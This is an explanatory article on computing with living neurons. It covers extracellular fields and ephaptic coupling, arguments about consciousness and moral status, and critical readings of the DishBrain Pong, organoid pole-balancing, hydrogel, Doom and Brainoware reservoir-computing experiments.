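# Computing with living neurons: the brain's electric fields and the moral status of biohybrid systems

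## Living neurons on electrodes and the electric fields they make

A biohybrid system is a device in which living cells and electronics exchange signals and together produce the output. The cells are usually human or rodent neurons grown on or around electrodes. Software sends electrical pulses to the cells, records their response and turns the recording into an action or a classification. In one experiment, the activity of a flat layer of cortical neurons controlled a simulated game.

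Much of the interest in such systems comes from how little power brains use. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (2023), a research programme written mostly at Johns Hopkins University, compares the human brain, which uses 10–20 watts, with the Frontier supercomputer, which uses 21 megawatts and has roughly the same estimated speed. The estimate of the brain's speed is loose, and the paper acknowledges that cell culture itself uses considerable energy.

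Neurons also differ from transistors physically. They have a metabolism, and the currents across their membranes make electric fields in the surrounding tissue, which can in turn affect the cells. Digital chips have fields too, but they are designed so that those fields don't affect the computation. Some theorists hold that consciousness depends on the brain's field, a view that leads easily to the claim that only living tissue could be conscious. That claim depends on a good deal of physiology. If it were true, a dish of neurons might have moral status, meaning that its interests would count for its own sake, while no digital computer could.

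### How a neuron fires

A neuron has a cell body (the soma), branches called dendrites that receive most of its input, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries its output. A thin fatty membrane separates the salty fluid inside the cell from the salty fluid outside. Pumps in the membrane push sodium out and potassium in. Some potassium leaks back out through open channels and takes positive charge with it, so the inside of a resting cell is negative relative to the outside. StatPearls, an online medical reference, gives the difference as about 60 millivolts (mV), while the cell-biology textbook chapter *Voltage-Gated Ion Channels and the Propagation of Action Potentials* gives about 70 mV. The membrane voltage is the voltage inside minus the voltage outside, or V<sub>m</sub> = V<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>e</sub>.

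If input makes the membrane voltage less negative and it reaches a threshold, voltage-sensitive sodium channels open. Sodium rushes in and drives the voltage to about +40 mV. The sodium channels then shut, potassium flows out, and the voltage falls slightly below its resting level. This pulse is called the action potential, or spike. The cell cannot fire again for a short time afterwards. Meanwhile, the current at each patch of membrane brings the next patch to threshold, so the spike travels down the axon.

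At the end of the axon, the spike reaches synapses, the junctions with other cells. Most synapses are chemical. The axon releases a neurotransmitter, which binds to the receiving cell and opens channels there. Ions flow through these channels and move the cell towards or away from its threshold. At the rarer electrical synapses, also called gap junctions, pores join the two cells directly and current passes without a transmitter. A neuron has roughly 1,000 synapses on average, according to StatPearls, and their combined effect determines whether and when it fires.

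### From membrane currents to a field

Every one of these currents leaves a trace outside the cell. When positive ions enter a dendrite at a synapse, they drain charge from the fluid around it, and physiologists call that spot a sink. An equal current has to leave the cell somewhere else along its length, at a source, and the circuit closes through the fluid outside. Because that fluid has some resistance, the current sets up voltage differences in it. Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch (2012), in *The origin of extracellular fields and currents*, give the voltage around a single point source in a uniform medium as

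V<sub>e</sub> = I / (4πσr)

where I is the current, σ the conductivity of the medium and r the distance from the source. The electric field is the steepness with which this voltage changes from place to place (strictly, its negative gradient). Around a point source its strength is I / (4πσr²). Physiologists usually give it in millivolts per millimetre and physicists in volts per metre; 1 mV/mm equals 1 V/m.

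In a medium with a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, a reasonable value for brain tissue, a current of one nanoampere produces a voltage of about 5 microvolts and a field of about 0.1 V/m at a distance of 50 micrometres (μm). At 100 μm, the voltage is half as large and the field a quarter as large. A real neuron produces a weaker voltage and field because its current sinks and sources partly cancel, and the voltage around such a pair falls with the square of the distance.

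A strong field therefore needs many cells. Buzsáki and colleagues single out two conditions for it, which are that the cells lie parallel and that their currents rise and fall together. The pyramidal cells of the cortex meet both because their long dendrites lie side by side and their currents are synchronized, so the signals recorded outside cells are largest there. The cerebellum is just as orderly but produces very small fields, because its computation is mostly local and does not need many cells to act together. Neural tissue can therefore be alive and active without having a strong large-scale field.

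The local field potential is the slow part of the voltage recorded outside cells, and many cells contribute to it. Researchers commonly set its upper limit at about 100 cycles per second. Synaptic currents dominate it because they last long enough to overlap, whereas a spike ends within two milliseconds. Buzsáki and colleagues remark that the name is unfortunate. The quantity is a potential, measured in volts, and estimating a field requires readings from at least two places.

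The endogenous field is the electric field that tissue makes by its own activity, as opposed to one that an experimenter imposes. Ephaptic coupling is the influence of the field outside neurons on their membrane voltage, without a synapse or gap junction. Membrane voltage is the difference between the voltages inside and outside the membrane, V<sub>m</sub> = V<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>e</sub>. If V<sub>e</sub> changes and V<sub>i</sub> does not change by the same amount, V<sub>m</sub> changes too, and the channels in the membrane respond to that change whatever its cause. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (Hunt and MacIver, 2026) traces the term "ephaptic" to Angelique Arvanitaki's work on squid giant axons in the 1940s.

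In ordinary conditions the effect is small. *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* (Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues, 2011) reports that voltage changes outside cells in the living brain are typically below 0.5 mV, and fields below 5 mV/mm (5 V/m). During epileptic seizures, fields can reach 100 V/m, according to Caltech's *Neurobiologists Find that Weak Electrical Fields in the Brain Help Neurons Fire*. *LFPy*, a paper on a simulation program of the same name, notes that neighbouring cells are typically decoupled electrically because the fluid between them conducts well. *Ephaptic coupling in white matter fibre bundles modulates axonal transmission delays* acknowledges that many people consider the influence on neural computation negligible.

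A field too weak to fire a resting neuron may still matter by shifting when a neuron already close to threshold fires. In the computer models in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* (Jæger and Tveito, 2026), one cell could alter its neighbour's spike timing, but it could directly trigger a spike only when the fluid between them conducted far worse than normal. Shifts in timing have also been reported in experiments on brain slices.

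### Cultures, organoids and electrode arrays

Laboratories grow neural tissue for these systems as neuron cultures or brain organoids. A neuron culture is a thin layer of separated neurons and supporting cells that settle on a surface and then grow new connections. A brain organoid is a three-dimensional cluster grown from stem cells, often made by reprogramming adult skin cells. Cells in organoids are packed about as densely as in a brain. The Johns Hopkins group's organoids are less than 0.5 mm across and contain fewer than 100,000 cells, and about 40% of their axons have myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up spikes. Other groups have grown organoids of 3–5 mm and kept them for more than a year. Most organoids fire spontaneously and respond to electrical stimulation.

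An electrode array is a chip with many small electrodes that stimulate nearby cells and record their voltage. The array in *Emergence of Deviance Detection in Cortical Cultures* has 26,400 electrodes, spaced 17.5 μm apart over an area of 3.85 by 2.1 mm, and can read up to 1,024 of them at once. The neurons are scattered over the array, so the experimenters scan the whole surface for activity before choosing which electrodes to use. A flat chip suits a flat culture, but an organoid touches it only on one side, so the Johns Hopkins group wants shells of electrodes that enclose the tissue.

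To send a signal into a culture, the software selects an electrode and applies a brief pulse, normally with a positive and a negative phase so that little net charge remains. In *Biomimetic Visual Information Spatiotemporal Encoding Method for In Vitro Biological Neural Networks*, each phase measured 500 mV and lasted 500 microseconds. The negative phase lowers the voltage in the fluid beside a neuron, which moves the nearby membrane towards its firing threshold.

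The spike tends to start in the axon initial segment, a stretch of axon next to the soma that is dense with sodium channels. A modelling study, *Block Phenomena During Electric Micro-Stimulation of Pyramidal Cells and Retinal Ganglion Cells*, placed the electrode 15 μm from the soma. The near side of the soma depolarised strongly, but the spike began in the initial segment and travelled both out along the axon and back into the soma. Experiments on cultures fit this. Radivojevic, Jäckel and colleagues (2016), in *Electrical Identification and Selective Microstimulation of Neuronal Compartments*, found that low voltages at the initial segment activated neurons immediately and selectively. Ronchi, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Single-Cell Electrical Stimulation Using CMOS-Based High-Density Microelectrode Arrays*, did the same with less than two picocoulombs of charge and recorded the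 response at the soma of the same cell.

From there the spike travels to the neuron's synapses, and some of the receiving cells fire. As sodium enters each of them, the voltage in the fluid nearby dips, and an electrode within range picks up the dip. At 20,000 readings a second, the electrode takes 20 readings during a one-millisecond spike. Software detects each dip larger than a set size, records its time and electrode, and sends the list to the decoder, the program that turns recorded activity into an action or a classification. In a closed loop, the action changes the state of a task, and the new state determines the next pulse.

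Electrical stimulation acts on the membrane in the same way as ephaptic coupling, so these devices show that a strong field outside a neuron can make it fire. The dispute is about the much weaker fields that the tissue itself makes. A decoder that uses only spike times discards the local field potential, but any effect of the field on the cells would remain.

### Living cells without a living body

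The pumps that keep sodium out and potassium in run on ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy for immediate use. Without a steady supply of ATP, the concentration differences run down, and the spikes, currents and electric field disappear. In this sense, metabolism is part of how neurons signal, in cultures and organoids as much as in brains.

Neurons in a dish depend on people and machines to supply nutrients, remove waste and hold the temperature steady. Even so, the 0.5 mm organoids of the Swiss company FinalSpark survived for about 100 days on average, according to Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons*. An animal maintains itself. It finds food, regulates its temperature and blood chemistry, and monitors its internal state, a capacity called interoception. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* connects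 this monitoring with maps of the self in the brainstem and suggests that ephaptic coupling may contribute to it, though it says this still needs confirmation.

Someone who thinks consciousness requires living, metabolising cells can count a neuron culture as a candidate, while someone who thinks it requires an organism with a body to keep alive has a reason to exclude the culture.

### The field gap

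The field gap is the difference between neural tissue, whose fields may affect its processing, and digital circuits, whose design prevents such effects. Silicon chips also have electromagnetic fields. Each transistor in a modern chip uses an electric field to switch, and every changing current in a wire has a field around it.

Digital design keeps stray fields from influencing the result. A logic gate treats any voltage in a high range as a 1 and any voltage in a low range as a 0, then outputs a clean voltage, so a small disturbance from a neighbouring wire disappears at the next gate. A clock similarly corrects timing, because a signal that arrives slightly early or late still counts in the same step. If a field does flip a bit, engineers treat that as a fault. A neuron also restores the size of its spikes, but no clock corrects their timing, so if a field slightly shifts when the cell fires,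 that shift can persist. This difference comes from how digital chips are designed, and it doesn't show that silicon or other non-living materials couldn't let fields influence their results.

A program can calculate a neural field without producing one. Most simulators compute the currents through the membranes of model neurons, then use them to calculate the voltages an electrode would record. *BlueRecording* does this for 4.2 million model neurons of the rat cortex, and its output is a list of numbers giving the signal at an electrode in the skull. The running computer does produce electric fields, but they depend on the layout of its circuits and memory, so the same program would produce different fields on a different machine.

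*ELFENN*, a paper on software built to include ephaptic coupling, points out that the field in such a calculation also has no effect on the model neurons. A model can include this effect, though. Jæger and Tveito solve for the inside of the cell, the membrane and the fluid outside together, so the calculated field changes the calculated spikes. Their model can reproduce what a field does to a neuron, but there is still no such field in the computer. Whether anything important is then missing depends on whether the field matters for its effects or for what it physically is.

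### Three questions and three positions

Claims about the field gap often conflate three questions: whether the field affects processing, whether it matters for consciousness, and whether only living tissue can supply it. Answering yes to one does not establish the next. For example, the field might sharpen the timing of spikes in circuits that control posture without contributing to any experience. Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain's Electric Fields*, an opinion article by the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt, moves from coupling across a cut in a slice of mouse hippocampus to suggesting that fields may be the main mechanism of consciousness. The slice experiment supports an effect between pieces of tissue, but drawing a conclusion about consciousness from that effect requires a separate theory of consciousness.

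A field theory of consciousness also doesn't settle what can produce the field. In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, McFadden (2025) argues that the brain's electromagnetic field is the substrate of consciousness, yet he proposes a route to potentially conscious hybrid computers that would combine digital computation with computation in a field. Field theorists can also separate consciousness from intelligence. *Consciousness: Matter or EMF?* (2023) allows that neurons, electronic circuits or even insect societies could be intelligent without the right field. On that view, a neuron culture's skill at a game is not evidence that it is conscious.

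Three positions on the field gap follow from different answers:

- Only living tissue will do, because consciousness depends on fields or other properties that living cells have and machines cannot supply.
- A non-living device could produce the right field, because what matters is the physical field and not the life of whatever generates it.
- The field can be simulated or left out, because what matters is the causal organisation of the system, and a program can either reproduce the field's contribution or do without it.

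## Training neuron cultures and organoids on games and control tasks

Much of the current interest in biohybrid systems goes back to DishBrain, a neuron culture that moved the paddle in a simplified version of Pong. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, reported that cultures of mouse and human neurons improved at the game within five minutes. Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company, did the work with several universities. The paper uses "sentience" to mean responsiveness to sensory impressions, a usage that other scientists disputed.

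Laboratories had connected cultures to simulated bodies long before DishBrain. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, traces the idea to Steve Potter's "animat", a simulated animal that moved according to a culture's activity. DeMarse and colleagues later used a culture to control the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft. DishBrain added several control groups and a theory of why a culture should improve even though experimenters cannot reward it.

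### How DishBrain plays Pong

The neurons came either from the cortex of mouse embryos or from human stem cells. The Murdoch Children's Research Institute supplied the stem cells, and the team turned them into cortical neurons. The team placed roughly 800,000 to 1 million cells on an electrode array and recorded from 1,024 electrodes, 626 in a sensory area and the rest in motor regions.

Eight electrodes in the sensory area delivered the state of the game. The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which electrode pulsed, an arrangement called place coding. The pulse rate rose steadily as the ball approached, from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's side. The team set each pulse at 75 mV so that whether a cell fired would still depend on its state.

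Every 10 milliseconds, the software counted the spikes in the motor regions. More activity in one set of regions moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down. Nobody had arranged the cells to suit this layout, so at first there was no reason to expect the "up" regions to become more active when the ball was high. The culture's responses had to change before the paddle could follow the ball.

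After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, and the game continued. After a miss, the electrodes delivered 150 mV pulses at random places and times for four seconds. Then, after a four-second pause, the ball started moving again in a random direction.

Most cultures were more active on one side than the other, which would have driven the paddle to one end, so the decoder scaled the activity of each motor region towards a target of 20 spikes a second. Because the decoder had no trained weights, any lasting improvement at the game had to come from the culture or from a fault in the set-up.

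### Why random pulses might work as a penalty

An animal learning a task gets food or some other reward, and dopamine helps change the neural connections that led to the reward. A culture of cortical neurons has no such system. Kagan and colleagues relied instead on the free energy principle, a theory developed by their co-author Karl Friston.

According to the theory, a system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it had a model that predicts its inputs. The surprise of an input s is −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the model assigns to it, so an unlikely input has high surprise. The theory works with a related quantity, the variational free energy F, which is never lower than the surprise:

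F ≥ −ln p(s)

A system can reduce F by changing its model to fit its inputs. It can also act on its surroundings so that the inputs fit the model, which is known as active inference. No model can predict random pulses, but a culture can avoid them by returning the ball. The theory therefore implies that the culture's activity should shift towards patterns that return the ball. Words such as "model" and "belief" are technical here and don't imply that the cells have any idea of a ball.

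To test the theory, Kagan and colleagues measured the information entropy of the spikes, which is the average surprise of the recorded responses. Entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random pulses. Both results fit the theory, but random pulses would probably produce more varied responses even in a network that learned nothing. When the team replaced the random pulses with silence, entropy rose even more, although the cultures improved less. Kagan and colleagues describe their entropy results as supportive but not conclusive.

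It also mentions a more ordinary explanation, which does not require neurons to minimise free energy. The regular burst after a hit may stabilise the culture's current connections, while the random pulses after a miss may disrupt them. Connections that produce hits would then last longer than those that produce misses.

### What the 399 sessions found

The main experiment had 399 sessions of 20 minutes each, divided among two groups of cultures and three controls.

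| Group | What moved the paddle | Sessions | Cultures or other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | A culture that received the game and feedback | 101 | 9 cultures |
| Human neurons | A culture that received the game and feedback | 138 | 11 cultures |
| Rest | An active culture that received no stimulation | 42 | 20 cultures |
| Empty chip | An array with growth medium but no cells | 80 | 6 chips |
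| Simulation | Random noise in software | 38 | 3 random seeds |

Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes with the last 15, mainly by rally length, which is the average number of hits before a miss. Only the mouse and human cultures improved. In the last 15 minutes, both had longer rallies than all three controls, and the human cultures did slightly better than the mouse cultures.

In the first five minutes, the human cultures had shorter rallies than the mouse cultures, the simulation and even the empty chips. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells at first controlled the paddle poorly, or were perhaps exploring. Part of the human cultures' improvement was a recovery from this below-chance start, so the size of the gain exaggerates how well they ended up playing. However, the poor start doesn't explain why they finished ahead of the controls.

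Results on other measures were less consistent. Both kinds of culture missed the opening ball less often as the session went on, but by the end the mouse cultures were not significantly better at this than the empty chips. The team also checked whether the cultures did better simply by moving the paddle more. The simulation moved it most, but this didn't improve its performance. A layer of human kidney cells, which don't fire spikes, didn't improve either.

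The 138 sessions with human cells came from only 11 cultures, and sessions with the same culture are likely to resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than 138 independent sessions would. The team didn't randomise the experiments and knew which condition it was running, although it hid the conditions where possible before the final analysis.

A device without working neurons can appear to play the game. Its electrode array picks up its own stimulation pulses, and the software can mistake them for spikes. Because the pulses encode the ball's position, this error can move the paddle in a useful direction. Kagan and colleagues suspected that this explained the apparent skill of some controls in their pilot studies. They first tried discarding moments when many electrodes recorded large signals at once, but this was unreliable, so they had the software ignore the motor regions whenever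 it sent a stimulation command. They also chose a layout of motor regions in which signals passing directly from input to output would be less likely to improve play.

### Does the feedback matter?

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. Some cultures received the usual random pulses. Others received no stimulation for the same length of time, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. For a third group, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued, so these cultures still received the ball's position but no feedback on their performance.

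Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved over the session. By the last 15 minutes, those with silence did better than those with no feedback, though the difference was smaller. Kagan and colleagues point out that the restart after the silence was itself unpredictable, which fits their theory.

The experiment shows that information about the ball wasn't enough to improve play. It doesn't fully show that linking action to feedback caused the improvement, because the three groups also received different amounts and patterns of stimulation. A stricter control would record the pulses one culture received while playing and deliver the same sequence to a second culture, whose activity had no effect on the game. If the second culture changed in the same way, the stimulation alone would explain the change. Kagan and colleagues suggest a test with stimulation decoupled from the game.

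The improvement was also short-lived. The team found no robust improvement from one session to the next over several days, and the cultures seemed to start over each time.

### Balancing a pole with mouse organoids

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, gave brain organoids a harder control problem. The controller has to push a virtual cart left or right to keep a pole on it from falling. Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues described the experiment in a December 2024 preprint, *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, and the journal Cell Reports published the study in 2026. The preprint covers 38 experiments on 16 organoids grown from mouse stem cells, with more than 125 hours of recording.

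Before training, the team looked for places on the array where it could detect spikes reliably, gave each place 50 pulses, and recorded the responses elsewhere. It measured the strength of the connection from place i to place j as the share of pulses at i that produced at least one spike at j within 10 milliseconds. The researchers used these measurements to pick two input neurons and two output neurons by hand. They picked others if the organoid never balanced the pole for more than 10 seconds in the first training cycle.

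The angle of the pole, θ, set the number of pulses per second at the two inputs:

f₁ = [7(0.15 − sin θ)]²

f₂ = [7(0.15 + sin θ)]²

(The preprint puts the 7 outside the square, but its pulse rates fit this form.) With the pole upright, each input received about 1.1 pulses a second. At a tilt of 16 degrees, when the attempt ended, one input received about 0.8 and the other about 8.9.

The decoder, like DishBrain's, didn't learn. It subtracted the smoothed firing rate of one output neuron from that of the other, limited the result to between −1 and 1, and multiplied it by 10 newtons to get the force on the cart.

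The training signals were separate. They went to other neurons and came only after the pole had fallen, when the average of the last 5 attempts was below the average of the last 20. In the random condition, the software stimulated five neurons picked at random from the training set. In the adaptive condition, it stimulated two, and it used reinforcement learning to choose them. Reinforcement learning is a method by which software adjusts its choices according to how well earlier choices turned out. Here it kept a value V for each training electrode and updated it after each attempt:

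V ← V + 0.3(R − V)E

R is how long the pole stayed up. E fades with time after the software uses that electrode, so an attempt mostly changes the values of electrodes used shortly before it. The software was more likely to send the next signal to electrodes with higher values.

During training, the connections in the organoid could therefore change, and the software could become better at choosing where to stimulate.

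### What the 46% figure measures

Each training cycle typically consisted of 15 minutes of attempts and 45 minutes of rest. The team scored a cycle by the 90th percentile of its balancing times and called it proficient if this score was above 20.5 seconds. The best of the simulated random controllers exceeded that threshold only 1% of the time. A proficient organoid therefore performed clearly better than chance, although the pole still eventually fell.

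| Training signals | Cycles | Proficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

The first two percentages each correspond to three cycles. The main evidence that random signals helped at all is that balancing times were somewhat longer with them than with no signals (p = 0.031). The difference between adaptive and random signals was much clearer.

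UC Santa Cruz publicised a larger contrast in *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task*, which gives success rates of 4.5% with random training and 46% with adaptive training. ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* reports the published study's figures as 2.3% without feedback, 4.4% with random feedback and 46% with continuous adaptive feedback, which almost match the preprint's. The data released with the study (Robbins, 2025) list 19 organoids, three more than the preprint, and 432 training cycles, the same as the total for the preprint's four groups.

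The 46% comes from experiments that used adaptive signals in every cycle. The 4.4% for random signals comes from experiments that switched between conditions, where adaptive signals reached 22.8%. Comparing 4.4% with 22.8% is fairer, because the preprint has no experiments with random signals in every cycle. Even so, those two conditions also differed in the number of neurons stimulated, since random signals went to five and adaptive signals to two. Stimulating randomly chosen pairs of neurons would have shown how much the choice of neurons mattered.

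According to the published abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Brain Organoids Learn to Solve Tasks*, the improvements didn't last through the 45-minute rest. This makes the doubling from 22.8% to about 46% harder to explain. If each organoid returned to its starting level during the rest, it couldn't build up skill from one cycle to the next. The software could still improve across cycles, because its estimates of which electrodes worked best don't fade while the organoid rests, and the preprint tracks those estimates across a whole experiment. Alternatively, the organoids may have differed between the two kinds of experiment, or the doubling may reflect the rise and fall in performance that Robbins and colleagues saw over several hours and couldn't explain.

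There is good evidence that the organoid contributed to the improvement in balancing the pole. In the published study, the improvement disappeared when the researchers blocked AMPA and NMDA receptors, through which neurons respond to glutamate. Blocking them wouldn't have affected software that balanced the pole without the organoid. But the drugs also stop ordinary signals from crossing many synapses, so the improvement could have disappeared because the organoid couldn't learn or because it couldn't pass the pole's angle to the output neurons. The experiment also doesn't test ephaptic coupling, because blocking synaptic currents weakens the electric field too.

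### A gel that improves at Pong

Robbins and colleagues mention that a hydrogel, a soft polymer full of water, also improved at Pong when researchers connected it to the game through electrodes. Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi reported the experiment in 2024 in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory when embodied in a simulated game environment*. The result complicates the findings from living neurons because the gel has no cells, synapses or metabolism. Electrical stimulation moves the ions inside it, and they take time to spread out again, so the current through the gel depends on earlier stimulation.

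If learning means that performance improves with experience, the gel learned. Before comparing it with an animal, most people would also want it to change because of the results of its actions, adjust when the task changes, and keep at least some of what it has learned. Improvement at Pong doesn't establish that a gel or a neuron culture does any of these things.

The gel's improvement at Pong shows that a rising score doesn't prove a system contains something like a brain. It doesn't prove that DishBrain worked in the same way as the gel, because DishBrain's empty chips contained liquid with ions in it and didn't improve, and its cultures did worse without feedback. But an empty chip is too weak a control, because growth medium has less memory of past stimulation than a gel. A better control would be a non-living material with similarly slow responses, run through the same software and feedback.

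A reversal test could also help distinguish learning from drift. After a culture had improved, experimenters could swap the motor regions so that activity that used to move the paddle up now moved it down. A culture that learned from feedback should get worse at first and then recover. There would be no particular reason to expect recovery in a material that had happened to drift towards a useful response.

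Measured against those expectations, the evidence on the role of synapses and the choice of training signals is stronger for the organoids than for DishBrain. Neither system has been shown to retain much of what it learned. Robbins calls the organoids' improvement short-term learning, which is reasonable if "learning" means a temporary change in how tissue responds.

### Doom and the problem of a decoder that learns

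In 2026 a developer connected human neurons on a CL1, a commercial device from Cortical Labs, to the shooting game Doom. The player moves through a three-dimensional building, finds enemies and shoots them. This requires far more information than the position of a ball, so the software that turns the game into electrical pulses, and the neurons' spikes into actions, has to do much more.

The developer warned that the decoder may learn to play by itself. Unlike DishBrain's decoder, which only compared activity in fixed regions, a decoder with adjustable weights can improve while the neurons stay the same. It might learn a strategy that scores well whatever the neurons do, such as turning and firing constantly. It might also learn to decode the neurons' immediate reactions to the stimulation. The culture would then carry information about the game, but only as a noisy channel between two pieces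 of software.

Researchers can test for this with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see what it contributed. Several would help:

- Set every spike count to zero. If the score stays the same, the decoder doesn't need the culture.
- Replace the spikes with random ones at the same average rate. This shows whether the decoder uses the information in the spikes or only their overall level.
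- Feed the decoder spikes that the culture produced in an earlier game. They have realistic patterns but no connection with what is now on the screen.
- Stop the decoder from changing and let the culture continue. Any further improvement must then come from the culture or from whatever software selects its stimulation.
- Replace the culture with a fixed model of how it responded to pulses before training. If the system still learns to play equally well, it didn't need any change in the neurons.

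The first three tests could show that the decoder depends on the culture's activity, but not that the culture learned, because a culture that only relayed signals would pass them too. Only the last two bear on whether the neurons learned. Each version also needs its own full training run, because a decoder trained on living neurons would probably fail once the spikes were replaced, even if it could have learned the game without them.

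Doom's difficulty therefore doesn't make the demonstration better evidence of learning than the Pong experiment. The simpler experiments have decoders that can't learn, so they leave fewer explanations for an improvement. People still influenced the results, however. Kagan and colleagues chose the motor layout after a selection algorithm had favoured it in a pilot study, and Robbins and colleagues chose well-connected neurons and replaced those that performed badly. Such choices resemble those made in designing any experiment, but they mean that the performance should be attributed to the whole system, including the people, and not to the neurons alone.

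### The comparison with deep reinforcement learning

Living neurons interest researchers partly because they might learn from less experience than artificial networks do. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues tested this in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025). They compared DishBrain cultures with three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, which train an artificial neural network by adjusting its connections according to the rewards it receives. The researchers limited the algorithms to about as much play as a culture could fit into a session. Under this limit, the cultures improved more than the algorithms did, and this held for several ways of presenting the game to the software.

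The comparison is about sample efficiency, meaning how much a system improves for a given amount of experience, not how well it can eventually play. Deep reinforcement learning usually needs many games to improve, but with enough of them it plays Pong far better than any culture has. Software can run simulated games much faster than real time, so needing many of them is rarely a practical problem. The result would matter more for a robot that has to learn from slow or expensive trials in the physical world.

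A score based on improvement also favours a player that starts badly, as the human cultures did. The choice of algorithms affects the result too, because one with settings suited to long training may do poorly in its first few dozen rallies, when a simpler learning method or a tuned version might do well. Several members of the DishBrain team carried out the comparison, so a test by an independent group, with algorithms chosen for short training, would be stronger evidence.

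The comparison covers one session at a time, which favors the cultures. A trained network can be saved, copied and used again the next day at the same level, but the DishBrain cultures had to improve from scratch in each session, so the total number of games they needed would keep growing over many sessions.

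## Reservoir computing with living tissue and the commercial platforms

The cultures that played Pong lost their skill between sessions. Reservoir computing doesn't need the tissue to keep any skill, because software does the learning. Experimenters send an input into a complex system, called the reservoir, and train a simple program to interpret its response. They don't train the reservoir itself, which can be neural tissue but can also be a simulated network or a piece of ceramic.

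### Two equations and a small example

Two equations describe the method:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t))

y = Wx

Here u(t) is the input at time step t, such as a set of pulses, and x is the state of the reservoir. With living tissue, x is usually a list of spike counts, one for each electrode. F is the rule that takes the reservoir from one state to the next, which in tissue is whatever the cells do. W is a table of weights called the readout, and y is the output. To classify an input, the software computes one weighted sum of the spike counts for each class and picks the class with the largest sum.

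Training changes only W. The experimenters send in inputs whose class they already know, record the states, and choose the weights that bring the outputs closest to the correct answers. A common method, ridge regression, minimises

Σ‖d − Wx‖² + λ‖W‖²

where d is the correct output and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The best W has an exact formula, so a computer can find it quickly.

A reservoir is useful if it remembers recent inputs for a while and if its response to two inputs together differs from the sum of its responses to each. Suppose the task is to report whether exactly one of two possible pulses arrived. The reservoir has three cells, all silent at the start. Cell 1 fires in the step after a pulse, and cell 2 fires in the step after cell 1. Cell 3 has a high threshold, so it fires only if a pulse arrives while cell 1 is active:

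x₁(t+1) = u(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₁(t)

x₃(t+1) = 1 if u(t) + x₁(t) = 2, and 0 otherwise

After two steps, the reservoir is in one of four states. The last column gives the output for the weights W = (1, 1, −2).

| Pulses | State (x₁, x₂, x₃) | y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Second only | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |

The output is right every time. A weighted sum of the pulses themselves couldn't do this, because if each pulse alone gives 1, both together give 2. The reservoir was therefore essential, but it didn't learn anything. Cell 3 had the same high threshold before and after training. Training produced only the three weights, which are stored in the computer.

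An easier task might not need the reservoir. For example, software could tell from the input alone whether the second pulse arrived. A good score therefore means little without a baseline in which the same kind of readout gets the input directly.

*Lead Zirconate Titanate Reservoir Computing for Classification of Written and Spoken Digits* (2026) compares a system that uses a ceramic as the reservoir with regression methods that don't. On handwritten digits, the ceramic system scored 2.4 percentage points higher than the best of these methods. On spoken digits, it scored 88.2%, while plain logistic regression scored 88.1%.

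### Brainoware

Brainoware, which Feng Guo's laboratory at Indiana University presented in 2023, used a human brain organoid as the reservoir. The organoid sat on a high-density electrode array that delivered patterns of pulses, and a trained readout decoded the organoid's firing rates.

The system's best-known task was identifying speakers, not recognising words, although news reports called it speech recognition. According to Popular Science's *A ‘brain organoid’ biochip displayed serious voice recognition and math skills*, the team converted 240 audio clips of eight Japanese men into electrical signals, and the system had to tell from a single vowel which man was speaking. The review *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* gives its accuracy as 78.0% ± 5.2%. Guessing among eight speakers would score 12.5%.

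The other task was to predict the Hénon map, a standard example of chaos. It produces two series of numbers, p and q, by repeating the same step:

p(n+1) = 1 − a·p(n)² + q(n)

q(n+1) = b·p(n)

With suitable values of a and b, the series never settles into a cycle, and a tiny change at the start soon produces different numbers. Predicting the series requires some memory of earlier values and, because of the squared term, a nonlinear response. The same review reports a regression score of 0.8233 for Brainoware with a linear regression readout.

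Brainoware's developers also claimed that the organoid itself learned. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* reports that accuracy on the speech task rose from about 51% to 78% with training, and that the organoid's functional connectivity (how closely activity in different places is related) changed. A better readout could explain the higher score but not the change in connectivity, which must have occurred in the tissue. But neural tissue also changes without training, so these results don't establish that the change in connectivity improved the score.

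Talavera and Ulmann (2025), in *Brain Organoid Computing*, point to the speed of training. On the chaotic series, Brainoware needed 4 epochs, or passes through the training data, to perform comparably to an LSTM, an artificial network with a built-in memory. The LSTM needed 50 epochs to outperform it. But the number of epochs doesn't show how long training takes. An organoid receives its pulses in real time, and the speaker task took two days, whereas a computer can process 240 short clips very quickly. Freethink's *Cyborg computer combining AI and human brain cells really works* adds that Brainoware was less accurate on speech than a conventional system and needed an incubator and other equipment that uses a lot of power.

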